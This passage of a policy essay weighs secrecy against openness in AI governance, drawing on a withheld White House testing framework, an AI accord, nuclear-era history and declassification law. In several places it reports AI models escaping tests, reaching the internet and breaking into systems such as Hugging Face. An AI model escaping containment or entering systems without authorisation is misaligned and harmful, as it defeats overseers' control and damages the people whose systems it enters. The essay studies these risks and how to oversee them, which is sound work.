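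The government answered in a letter on October 30. Officials had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would withhold all of them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). An accompanying index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

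The government withheld the framework under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires agencies to withhold, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps a passage in it draws on the secret benchmarks, but the law would still require the government to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the classified part. According to the letter, nothing could be separated, which seems unlikely because Trump had already published the framework's basic outline in the order. Officials may instead have classified the framework later. Obama's 2009 order lets them do this after somebody has requested a document, but only one document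 at a time and with a senior official involved.

Exemption 5 is also a poor fit for a final document that the White House had discussed with outside companies. The exemption exists largely to protect drafts and advice, so it better fits another record in the index, a draft executive order on AI security from May 24. The court decides whether any of the exemptions apply, and it can read the withheld pages in private.

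The office that wrote the letter has meanwhile changed hands. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who carried out the June order, left in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will run the office until the Senate confirms a successor. An intelligence chief is perhaps unlikely to reverse the decision. But Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the framework, whatever the court decides about the public's right to read it.

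### The September accord

On September 29 the White House took a more public approach with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

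Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially regarding cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies might pass very different tests.

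Anyone can read the accord, which makes it easier to criticize than the framework. On December 3 administration officials met the companies to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

| Deadline | Step | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | No announcement promised |
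| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems unexpectedly | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place | No announcement promised |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance | No announcement promised |

The deadline for hiring auditors thus falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The gap may not matter much at first, since auditors can start with a company's existing controls, but it gives companies time to settle the standards with the auditors who will later judge them.

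The one promised announcement should tell the public how each company plans to prevent break-ins like those at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, which showed that the problem is real. Auditors are to judge whether each plan works, but they report to the company's own board, and none of the steps agreed on December 3 commits a company to publishing the auditors' reports.

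## Whether advanced AI needs more secrecy

Most of the secrecy described so far went further than safety required. But several people who worry about dangerous AI want companies to guard their work much more closely, because a thief can copy a model file and an employee can explain a training method in an hour. They mainly want to protect technical recipes, the information whose secrecy is easiest to justify. It is harder to know how long such secrets would last and whether the secrecy rules would stay limited to recipes.

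### What a thief would get

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case for tighter security in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Whoever steals a model's weights gets the result of all the money and work that went into it, and can run the copy without the owner's safeguards. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would do a rival little good. He worried much more about the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. China could immediately use such a model to develop its successors, even if Chinese companies had been far behind.

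He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection even sooner. He estimated that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. Two years of unpublished methods would then be worth about ten times as many chips, and four years about a hundred times. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. Yet he wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies knew the most important secrets, and that the companies hardly checked their backgrounds. Prosecutors had just accused a Google employee of taking AI code by pasting it into a notes program and saving the notes as PDFs.

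Aschenbrenner wanted data centers cut off from the internet, constant monitoring of staff, strict limits on what information each employee could see, and regular test attacks by the NSA. He doubted that any company could keep out determined Chinese spies without the government's power to vet employees and threaten leakers with prison. Much of this would protect files without hiding facts from the public, but the limits on information and the threat of prison would also discourage employees from reporting dangers.

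A company can also help a rival without losing any files, because news that something is possible can be an information hazard. Governments hesitated to pay for atomic bombs while nobody knew whether the work would take years or decades. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, therefore counts the bomb's feasibility among the most important secrets. The Soviets expanded their program in 1942, when spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) adds that Stalin already knew about the American project, but that seeing the bomb used affected him profoundly. An impressive demonstration of an AI model might likewise persuade a rival government to start a crash program. Keeping only technical methods secret would not prevent this, but hiding what a model can do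 would withhold the information the public most needs.

### What a lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants to protect the American lead partly for safety. He argues that with a lead of one or two years, developers could spend an extra six months on keeping their models under control at the most dangerous stage, but that with a lead of only a month or two, they would have to race.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if developers share their code and scientific insights, they may reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, and a team that uses a slow or costly safety method could lose to one that skips it. But he also thought openness might make it harder for a small group to monopolize the benefits of AI. He favored partial openness, in which outsiders could contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.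 He called his analysis preliminary and noted that whether openness is desirable may depend on how much weight one gives to future generations.

The argument for a lead depends on the leader using it for safety. A company could instead use it to sell more products, and outsiders might not be able to tell. OpenAI was among the leading companies in June 2026, when an alert about its models reaching the internet failed to stop a test. A company's promise to slow down when it matters is more credible if outsiders can check that it has done so.

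In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider protecting the same secrets for almost the opposite reason. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They think an American government project to win the race would carry a high risk of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over the AI itself. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous development worldwide by monitoring the large numbers of chips it requires. Every published method for training AI with less computation reduces the number of chips needed, making a hidden project harder to find. On this reasoning, a government might restrict some methods even if no country had a lead to protect.

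Barnett and Scher also ask whether strong security could do harm by keeping foreign governments from seeing what a project is doing. In one of their scenarios, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This works only if security is good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments follow the project's progress. It is hard to see how anyone could reliably build security to that standard.

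### How long the secrets would last

The Manhattan Project operated in wartime at a remote site, and censors read its scientists' mail. Ord estimates that its key ideas and those of the British program still reached Moscow between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. In September 1941, a spy in London sent the Soviets a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb, around the time American scientists were learning of the report's contents.

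Ord expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate even from a company with security as good as Los Alamos's. At the pace of progress Aschenbrenner assumes, keeping a secret for two months is equivalent to having only about a fifth more computing, while keeping it for two years is equivalent to having ten times the computing. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on where a company would fall in Ord's range. Ord concludes that developers can't build powerful AI first and leave safety until the end, because rivals would be too close behind.

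He grants that only the Soviets spied so successfully, helped by communist sympathizers who may have no modern equivalent. He also reports a common estimate that spying gave the Soviets the bomb one or two years sooner. That gives Aschenbrenner some support, since he thinks a lead of a year or two would be decisive.

Rivals can also discover things for themselves. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it, and only one other physicist is known to have had the idea over the next six years. After the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. An AI company can't easily know whether its rivals will take years or only a week to reach its best idea themselves.

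Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the graphite measurement that Fermi agreed not to publish. Publishing it might have corrected a German mistake. But Ord notes that Soviet scientists had openly published work on how graphite and heavy water behave in reactors, and that the countries that most needed it seem not to have noticed. If so, the Germans' mistake persisted partly because they missed published work. A modern rival could avoid that oversight by having an AI model read every journal.

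### Zaidi and Dafoe's recommendation

Zaidi and Dafoe expect secrecy to play a central part in governing any powerful technology. They advise policymakers to weigh each decision to expand it and to make sure institutions have an internal counterbalance to each expansion. They also advise them to consult people with a wide range of views, involve technical experts in major strategic decisions, and be wary of warnings about imminent threats. This advice rests on four claims about what secrecy does, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

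The best-supported claim is that secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information. Groves's career is evidence for this, as is the Soviet biological weapons program, which generals ran with almost no political oversight. The claim applies somewhat less when several rival companies each hold their own secrets, because none of them controls everything. But a single national AI project would bring those secrets together under one management. Its overseers would then need their own access to the facts, or they would depend on the project's director for information, as Truman did in April 1945.

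Zaidi and Dafoe also claim that secrecy makes organizations think badly. Ord's history gives the example of Lyman Briggs, who ran the early American atomic bomb program. When Britain sent the United States its report on how to build a bomb, Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and an Australian physicist had to cross the Atlantic to find out why nobody had replied. On the other side, Aschenbrenner points to trading firms that stay profitable while keeping valuable methods secret for years. But those firms find out quickly when they are wrong because they lose money, while the designers of a secret test for AI models might not discover a mistake until a dangerous model had passed.

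The claim that secrecy undermines cooperation has weaker support. Zaidi and Dafoe say secrecy does this partly because people who don't know the secret tend to favor cooperation more than those who do, but the polling evidence they give is mixed. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, though 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October, only 17 percent supported international control through the UN Security Council, but 67 percent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war.

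Secrecy has also helped rivals cooperate. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, before opponents in either country could object to the meeting. Israeli and Palestinian negotiators met in secret in Norway for months in 1993 before announcing the Oslo Accords. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones, and both governments kept this secret, which made it easier to avoid a wider war. American and Chinese officials might need similar privacy to discuss a dangerous AI model.

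Kissinger's trip and the Oslo talks are easier to defend than the silence over Korea. Nixon announced the trip within a week, and the Oslo negotiators published their agreement, so people could judge the results. Americans did not officially learn about the Soviet pilots until long after the war. In the diplomatic cases, each side also knew what the other was proposing. Two governments that hide their AI projects from each other have much less information on which to base an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation between the United States, Russia and China. The study found that countries could share complex safety technology only if they trusted each other, because sharing it risked exposing sensitive information.

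Zaidi and Dafoe argue that frightening claims lead to more secrecy, which makes the claims harder to check. *Are you really in a race?* describes two American weapons programs that began with a mistaken belief about a rival. The Manhattan Project's founders feared a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany decided against a comparable effort. In the late 1950s Americans hurried to build long-range missiles because they believed the Soviets were ahead, but the Soviets had decided in 1958 not to build up their own.

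The scientists of 1939 still had reason to take the danger seriously, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe and they had no way to rule it out. But according to Ord, the American and British governments did surprisingly little spying on the German program until late in the war. A good response to a warning is to look for evidence that could disprove it, and the warning in Aschenbrenner's essay should be tested in the same way. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Anyone could check some of his evidence, such as Google DeepMind's statement that its security was at the lowest level on its scale. But outsiders still can't check whether the leak took place, because a successful theft may leave no public trace.

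Zaidi and Dafoe advise consulting widely, but they don't discuss the risk that each additional person who knows a secret might reveal it. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was one of the technical experts. The risk is smaller if the people consulted need only the results and not the methods behind them, as the National Research Council's committee found when it studied encryption policy. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that their history is in some sense a single case, and that they had far better sources on the American side than on the Soviet side. The later cases of radiation experiments and biological weapons make their advice more convincing than the evidence of the 1940s alone would.

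### Whether openness makes a society stronger

Some writers argue that openness makes a country safer even against its enemies. Niels Bohr spent years trying to persuade governments of this. The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb* explains that he thought openness could remove the fear that drives an arms race, and that he made the case in an open letter to the United Nations in 1950. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that openness makes a nation stronger. He accepted that it helps adversaries, but thought that a society gains more than it gives away.

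Kantrowitz's main argument was that open debate corrects errors that powerful people want to keep. Anyone can fix an ordinary mistake without embarrassing the boss, but powerful people protect what he called "cherished errors" for the sake of money or prestige. In open science, critics can attack these errors in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the outcome depends on who has more political strength. He thought secrecy could still work well for a short time, as it did in the Second World War, because the scientists had learned their habits in open universities. He expected those habits to decay over decades.

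Kantrowitz also cited the NSA's complaint that a few professors working on cryptography, without access to its secrets, might discover things that would help foreign governments. He reasoned that the agency must therefore have believed that other countries' secret laboratories would miss ideas that a small open community could find.

The essay gives few examples, and some of the evidence goes against it. After more than twenty years of working in secret, the NSA, along with IBM, understood an attack on ciphers that academics did not publish until about 1990. Technology companies develop most of their products in secret without obvious decay, though customers eventually test what they sell. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Aftergood (2006) also reports the political scientist Kristin Lord's objection that information about military strength can reveal that a country is weak and encourage a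 stronger one to attack, and that some countries have real conflicts of interest that disclosure would not settle.

Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions, which makes his position more moderate than it sounds. Voters could decide whether to license powerful AI models without having the weights, but they would need to know how often models escape their tests. That figure would be of little use to a foreign spy.

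### Where AI differs from the bomb

People who want AI secrecy and people who fear it both draw on the history of the atomic bomb, so the differences between the two technologies matter. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies won't transfer.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although the knowledge of how to build them spread long ago. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for nuclear security research, attributes this to controls on enriched uranium and plutonium, military alliances, the threat of sanctions and a widespread belief that countries should not acquire the bomb. Because these barriers held, the failure of secrecy did not lead to disaster. Someone who steals an AI model needs no rare material to use it, so guarding the model's weights is more important than guarding a bomb design. Training a new frontier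 model, however, takes a great many chips, and governments can find the buildings that hold them. While that remains true, secrecy about training methods is less essential, but better methods gradually weaken this barrier by reducing the number of chips needed.

Someone who steals an AI model's weights can copy them endlessly, and the owner can never get them back. A stolen bomb is only one bomb, and someone who steals a bomb's design still needs factories to build it. This difference justifies giving the weights, but nothing else about the model, more protection than most nuclear information received.

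Governments ran the early nuclear programs, while companies build most advanced AI. Competition gives each company a reason to spend too little on security, because precautions slow its research while rivals continue at full speed. Aschenbrenner is probably right that required security standards would solve this better than voluntary ones. But private ownership weakens the case for letting companies hide more from the public, since voters can't remove their executives.

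**Civilian uses.** In the 1940s hardly anyone outside the military had a practical use for nuclear technology. AI is already part of ordinary work, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that many more organizations can develop it. Broad secrecy is therefore harder to justify, because it could keep doctors, programmers and teachers from learning how their tools fail. It is also less effective, because more people are working on the same problems and may find the same answers.

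A country that can answer any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding to a country's power. A lead in AI could therefore be worth more than a lead in bombs. That is a reason to guard the lead, and an equally good reason to watch whoever has it, since their power over everyone else could keep growing.

After August 1945 people could see what an atomic bomb did to a city, even though its design was secret. The risks of losing control of an AI model are more theoretical, and AI companies hold much of the evidence about them. Secrecy about test results and accidents is less justified for AI than it was for the bomb, because the public has seen no comparable disaster and needs this information to judge the danger.

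## Rules that keep secrecy narrow

Keeping an AI model's weights secret while publishing its accidents requires someone to separate the two kinds of information and keep them separate for years. American officials and scientists have tried to do this with nuclear and military secrets since 1945. They have limited what agencies may keep secret and for how long, and they have set up reviewers who can overrule an agency. Limits on what can be secret have worked best for scientific papers. Time limits and appeals have released large amounts of old material, but usually long after the decisions it concerned.

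### Limiting what can be secret

In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, a Caltech scientist who advised him, how much of the Manhattan Project's work the Army could release. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Urey, reported about two weeks later. It accepted that close control of science might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that over twenty years such control "would weaken us disastrously". The physicist John Manley, who later reviewed weapons papers under the system the committee designed, published long extracts from the report in *Physics Today* in November 1950.

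The committee sorted information into three classes. Reviewers would immediately release basic science with little direct use in weapons, along with some industrial chemistry. For information that served both science and weapons production, the timing of release would depend on international events. Weapon designs, production figures and the size of the stockpile would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really fallen.

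The system gradually worked for scientific papers. Reviewers released only about 500 documents in 1946, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, and many outside scientists dismissed this as insignificant. But in September 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission let laboratories publish some kinds of research without a formal review, and 60 percent of the 1,250 papers declassified in 1949 never went through the central office.

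It worked much less well for facts that citizens needed. The committee had wanted the president and Congress to decide what to say about the stockpile, but five years later Manley could find no clear procedure for making that decision. He traced the path of an imaginary article about the hydrogen bomb, written by a commission employee who had carefully avoided every secret. It might pass through ten offices and divisions of the commission, then the military and the State Department, and, if it had not "expired along the route", reach the president.

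The committee also recommended releasing all medical research at once, unless it had to stay secret "for other reasons". Joseph Hamilton, whose group had injected patients with plutonium, sat on the medical subcommittee. In 1947 Colonel Haywood wrote to H. A. Fidler, who had been secretary to the reviewers, ordering officials to hide experiments that might provoke lawsuits. The committee's exception was so open-ended that it could cover an order like Haywood's.

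In the 1980s the dispute moved to universities, because officials feared that Soviet agents were collecting American research there. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that open science had contributed little to Soviet gains. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) directed that fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that wanted to control federally funded research of this kind had to classify it rather than informally pressure the researcher, and had to consider classification before awarding the grant.

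Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone, but an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned of a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions under other statutes, such as the export laws that Daniel Bernstein later challenged. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, when pressure to restrict research was high. The rule offers only classification or openness, so the bird flu board had no good option in 2011. It also excludes research that companies keep to themselves, so it does not cover most work on frontier models.

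In 1995, a National Research Council committee advised the Energy Department to build "high fences around narrow areas" (National Academies, *Summary of Recommendations*), with strict security for a few subjects and little or none for the rest. Under its proposals, anyone who wanted to keep a subject secret would have to justify it. Officials would cite the paragraph of the classification guide that required each classification, and every new secret document would carry a schedule for review.

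The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) proposed 62 topics for release and 137 for stronger protection, on the grounds that fewer people guarding less material could guard it better. It also explained why some secrets last longer than others. An adversary can learn a plan or a decision only by stealing it, because nobody can discover it in a laboratory. Any skilled investigator can discover a fact of nature. A technique falls between the two, since a rival may find the same method or a different one that works as well.

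The group did not fully accept the burden of proof that the council had proposed. It wanted officials to err on the side of protection when judging what might help terrorists or new nuclear states. It also asked Congress to end the "born secret" rule by limiting Restricted Data to information that the energy secretary designates, but Congress did not change the definition. Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that choosing an agency head committed to openness matters more than rewording a policy. He thought O'Leary's successors were more like her predecessors than like her.

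### Expiry dates

Under Obama's 2009 order, an official who classifies information must set a date or event for its release, normally within ten years and within 25 at most. An event can be the better choice, since a launch date stops being sensitive at the launch and a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once people have fixed it.

President Clinton's 1995 order introduced automatic declassification at 25 years. Agencies had been able to keep old files secret by doing nothing, but now they had to review the files if they wanted to keep any of them closed. They released roughly 200 million pages in each of the next two years. Some of these releases were mistakes, and after officials found nuclear secrets in boxes already open to the public, Congress required much closer checks in 1998. Nuclear information classified as Restricted Data has no expiry date.

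Agencies can also get exemptions at 25 years, and more limited ones at 50 and 75. An exemption can cover a whole category of files, which leaves the deadline with little force. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) argues that the exceptions usually cancel the later deadlines, so some records stay secret "essentially forever".

### Overruling the agencies

In the mid-1990s Congress set up a commission on government secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, published in 1997, described secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one where the public cannot know how much of it exists or what it contains. About three million officials and contractors could classify information. Except for nuclear data, no statute defined what should be classified.

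The commission proposed a law with these main rules:

- Officials must weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, and leave the information unclassified if they have significant doubt.
- Secrecy ends after ten years unless the agency certifies a current risk.
- It ends after 30 years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or ongoing government activities.
- Nobody may use the law to withhold information from Congress.

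The amount of information that narrower definitions would release depended on how much was wrongly secret, which nobody knew. Blanton (2016) told Congress in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious* that people who ran the system had put overclassification at 5 to 10 percent. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under Reagan, had put it at 90 percent. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* warned that narrower categories would be no "silver bullet", because determined officials would find a way around them.

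Members of the commission introduced a bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but it never became law. A president can rewrite an executive order alone, but would have needed Congress to change a statute. The rule about doubt, for example, was in Clinton's 1995 order, but President George W. Bush dropped it in 2003 and Obama restored it in 2009.

Appeals have limited secrecy more than urging agencies to be open has. Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document for release. If the agency refuses on appeal, or does not act within a year, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, set up under the same 1995 order. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* lists the panel's members as officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the national security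 advisor and the director of national intelligence. The panel decides by majority vote, so an agency that would be embarrassed by a document's release has no veto.

By the autumn of 2015 the panel had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released further information from over 1,800, including 694 in full, according to *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). It was published on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group whose staff file many of the appeals. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2011) gives a lower success rate, 65 percent of the documents reviewed up to 2010. Either way, officials from other agencies usually found that the first agency had withheld too much. This doesn't mean most secrets are unjustified, because people choose which refusals to appeal, and by 2010 about 92 percent of requests had produced at least part of a document without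 reaching the panel.

The panel is very slow. In 2024, LLRX counted 1,195 pending appeals, 58 percent of them from just two researchers. Journalists rarely use it because they can't wait ten years. Agencies do not treat its decisions as precedents, and it publishes no real opinions, so it may have to correct the same mistake again and again. On August 31, 2026, it released 38 documents in response to an appeal numbered 2008-026, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*. The newest of those documents dated from 1975. (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, runs the panel and issued new procedures for it in 2026.)

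Congress gave outsiders more power over the files on President Kennedy's assassination. Under a 1992 law, a board of five private citizens could order the files released, and only the president could overrule it. A draft of the Assassination Records Review Board's final report attributes the board's influence partly to good timing, since the Cold War had ended and people were worried about excessive secrecy. Still, the board's work shows that private citizens can make such decisions.

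### Bringing in a wide range of views

Zaidi and Dafoe advise consulting widely, but this is hard when most of the people worth consulting are not allowed to see the facts. Giving a few critics clearance is a start, but their objections also have to be read. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report, and the public could not read the 1949 annexes opposing the hydrogen bomb until the 1970s. A useful right to dissent in writing would therefore ensure that objections reach the person making the decision and receive a written reply, and would set a date for publishing whatever is not secret. The State Department has had a channel for dissenting messages since 1971. The department promises a reply and forbids retaliation, but it normally keeps the messages inside the government.

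Legislators need technical help to oversee secret programs. In 2003, after a briefing on secret NSA surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". The rules prevented him from consulting his staff, so he said he could not evaluate the program, much less endorse it. In 1995 Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which employed scientists to advise it. To oversee secret AI tests, members of Congress will need specialists with security clearances who work for them, not for the agency briefing them.

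People who live with a technology's risks usually want different information than experts do. The Department of Energy held 28 public meetings after O'Leary's first disclosures and heard from more than 1,000 people. Many wanted data about health and pollution, but they generally agreed that critical details of weapon design should stay secret. For AI, the affected groups would include hospitals, banks and the owners of systems that models have entered. These groups could advise on when to warn people without seeing any code.

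Foreign partners can notice mistakes that a government's own officials miss, and some share the risk. By mid-1950 American, British and Canadian scientists had met four times to agree on what to declassify from their joint wartime work. One of the British delegates in 1947 was Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. Consulting allies can therefore expose secrets, though a government can reduce that danger by asking them about results and rules instead of methods. In 1995 the National Academies suggested that in exchanges with Russia, each country could veto publication of the information it had supplied.

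### When critics are captured or silenced

Critics who receive a clearance may become less critical. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Kissinger in 1968 that people with access to the most sensitive secrets soon stop learning from anyone without it, because they keep wondering what the other person would say if he knew what they knew. Wellerstein, whose history the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, likewise found that critics of secrecy who join the government often adapt to it.

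Advisers who don't adapt can lose their role. Oppenheimer lost his clearance. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding Jason, a group of academic scientists who study secret problems for the government, after it refused to accept members DARPA had proposed. In July 2014 the government replaced 11 founding members of the biosecurity board that had split over bird flu, including Michael Osterholm, who had publicly criticized the reversal. The change may have been routine, since officials said they wanted new expertise and the members had served for nine years. Fixed terms would have made it easier to tell whether it was.

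These cases are a better argument for regulating how cleared critics are appointed and removed than for giving up on them. Somebody other than the agency they criticize should choose and pay them. They should serve fixed terms, and anyone who wants to remove one early should have to prove misconduct to an outside judge. Critics without clearances would still be needed. Meselson's team traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax using gravestones, interviews and weather records, and nobody could threaten to cut off the team's access to those.

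### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for months, with access to its internal models, logs and staff, but reports to someone outside the company. In ordinary pre-release testing, outsiders examine a finished model for a few weeks. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since the late 1970s, and regulators move them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

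The arrangement would suit AI because many of the important facts appear before a model is finished. An evaluator at OpenAI who received the same alerts as the staff would have known about the problem and might have raised the alarm weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Embedded evaluators can be captured too. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. But her secret recordings, published in 2014, showed Fed supervisors reluctant to confront Goldman. An AI evaluator therefore needs the right to take a serious finding to a regulator without permission from the company or a supervisor. The evaluator should also publish regular summaries,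 from which the company may remove only specified technical details.

Tiered access lets some people see more than others, and biologists have used it to manage access to dangerous data. Governments have long used tiers, with discouraging results. The Moynihan Commission recalls that a House subcommittee found 62 different markings on sensitive but unclassified information in 1971, and more than 50 were still in use 25 years later. Officials often invented them without specific legal authority. A company or agency can avoid this by having few tiers and publishing who qualifies for each.

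### Proving a fact without revealing the secret

Sometimes an outsider needs to confirm one fact and nothing else. When a country offers nuclear warheads for dismantling, for example, arms inspectors must know that each warhead is real, but its design is secret. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a test that would show whether a warhead is real without revealing anything about its design.

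The inspectors first need one warhead they trust, such as one they have picked at random from a deployed missile. Technicians fire neutrons through it toward a grid of detectors. The counts would normally form a crude picture of the inside, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels the picture. Suppose the trusted warhead lets *t* neutrons through to one detector, and both sides have agreed on a final total of *N*. The host loads that detector with *N* − *t*, so an identical warhead brings the count to *N*. Every other detector also reads *N*, so the inspectors see a blank image. A fake that lets through *u* neutrons instead brings the count to *N* − *t* + *u*, which leaves a mark on the image.

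The host could still cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with the trusted warhead and which with the one being inspected. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, its chance of escaping detection is 1 in 2 in one round and 1 in 1,024 in ten. Real neutron counts also vary randomly around an average, and the amount of variation could reveal *t*. The starting counts must vary in the same statistical way so that the final readings look like ordinary noise around *N*.

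In 2016 the Princeton researchers tried this on arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel, which avoids electronics that either side might secretly alter. The researchers could tell when someone had changed the arrangement, while matching objects produced only noise. Two years later, a group at MIT used a different method to distinguish mock-ups containing uranium from fakes with lead instead. No arms treaty uses either method, and neither team tested a real warhead. Inspectors would still need to find a warhead they trusted to be real.

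AI companies could already use a simpler tool, the cryptographic hash. This is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file but does not, in practice, reveal its contents. A company could publish the hash of its incident log every week. A regulator that later obtained the log could then check that nobody had rewritten it. The hash would not show whether staff had recorded every incident, so the regulator would still need an evaluator inside the company. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also calls for faster work on technology for checking agreements between parties that distrust each other.

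### Sorting one company's secrets

The table shows how these tools could be combined for a hypothetical AI company with a frontier model. It is a proposal, since no existing law divides the company's information this way, and the time limits in particular are matters of judgment.

| Information | Who should know | Who decides | For how long | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Staff who need them; evaluators may test the model but not copy it | The company, above a legal minimum for security | While a stolen copy would be dangerous, with a yearly review | Evaluators denied access; the company, against a government order |
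| Algorithmic secrets | Staff who need them; evaluators when a method affects safety | The company; the government only under a specific law | Two years for a government restriction, renewable with written reasons | The company and the researchers |
| Dangerous test details | Evaluators, cleared scientists, and people who can repair the weakness | A public testing body with outside scientists | Until repair, with a review every six months | Qualified researchers denied access; the company |
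| Test conclusions | Everyone | Legislators, by law | Published at release, or within 30 days of first internal use | The company, to seek a short delay |
| Incident reports | The victim at once, a regulator within 72 hours, then everyone | The regulator | Until repair, normally 90 days at most | The victim, employees and the company |
| Rules of government review | Everyone | Legislators and the agency, after public comment | No secrecy | Developers and members of the public |

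Appeals would go to a panel that, like the Kennedy board, has a majority of private citizens. The panel would have deadlines and publish its reasons as far as possible. Its decisions would also bind the agency or company in similar cases, which the interagency panel has never managed to achieve. The new panel's decisions could still be appealed in court.

A model's weights resemble a military plan in the Energy Department's terms, because a rival can steal those exact numbers but is very unlikely to rediscover them. Long-term secrecy can therefore work. Supporters of open models would object that outsiders can study a model better when they have its weights. They would be right about many models, so the first row should apply only to those whose theft would be seriously dangerous. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would give the government much more control over security.

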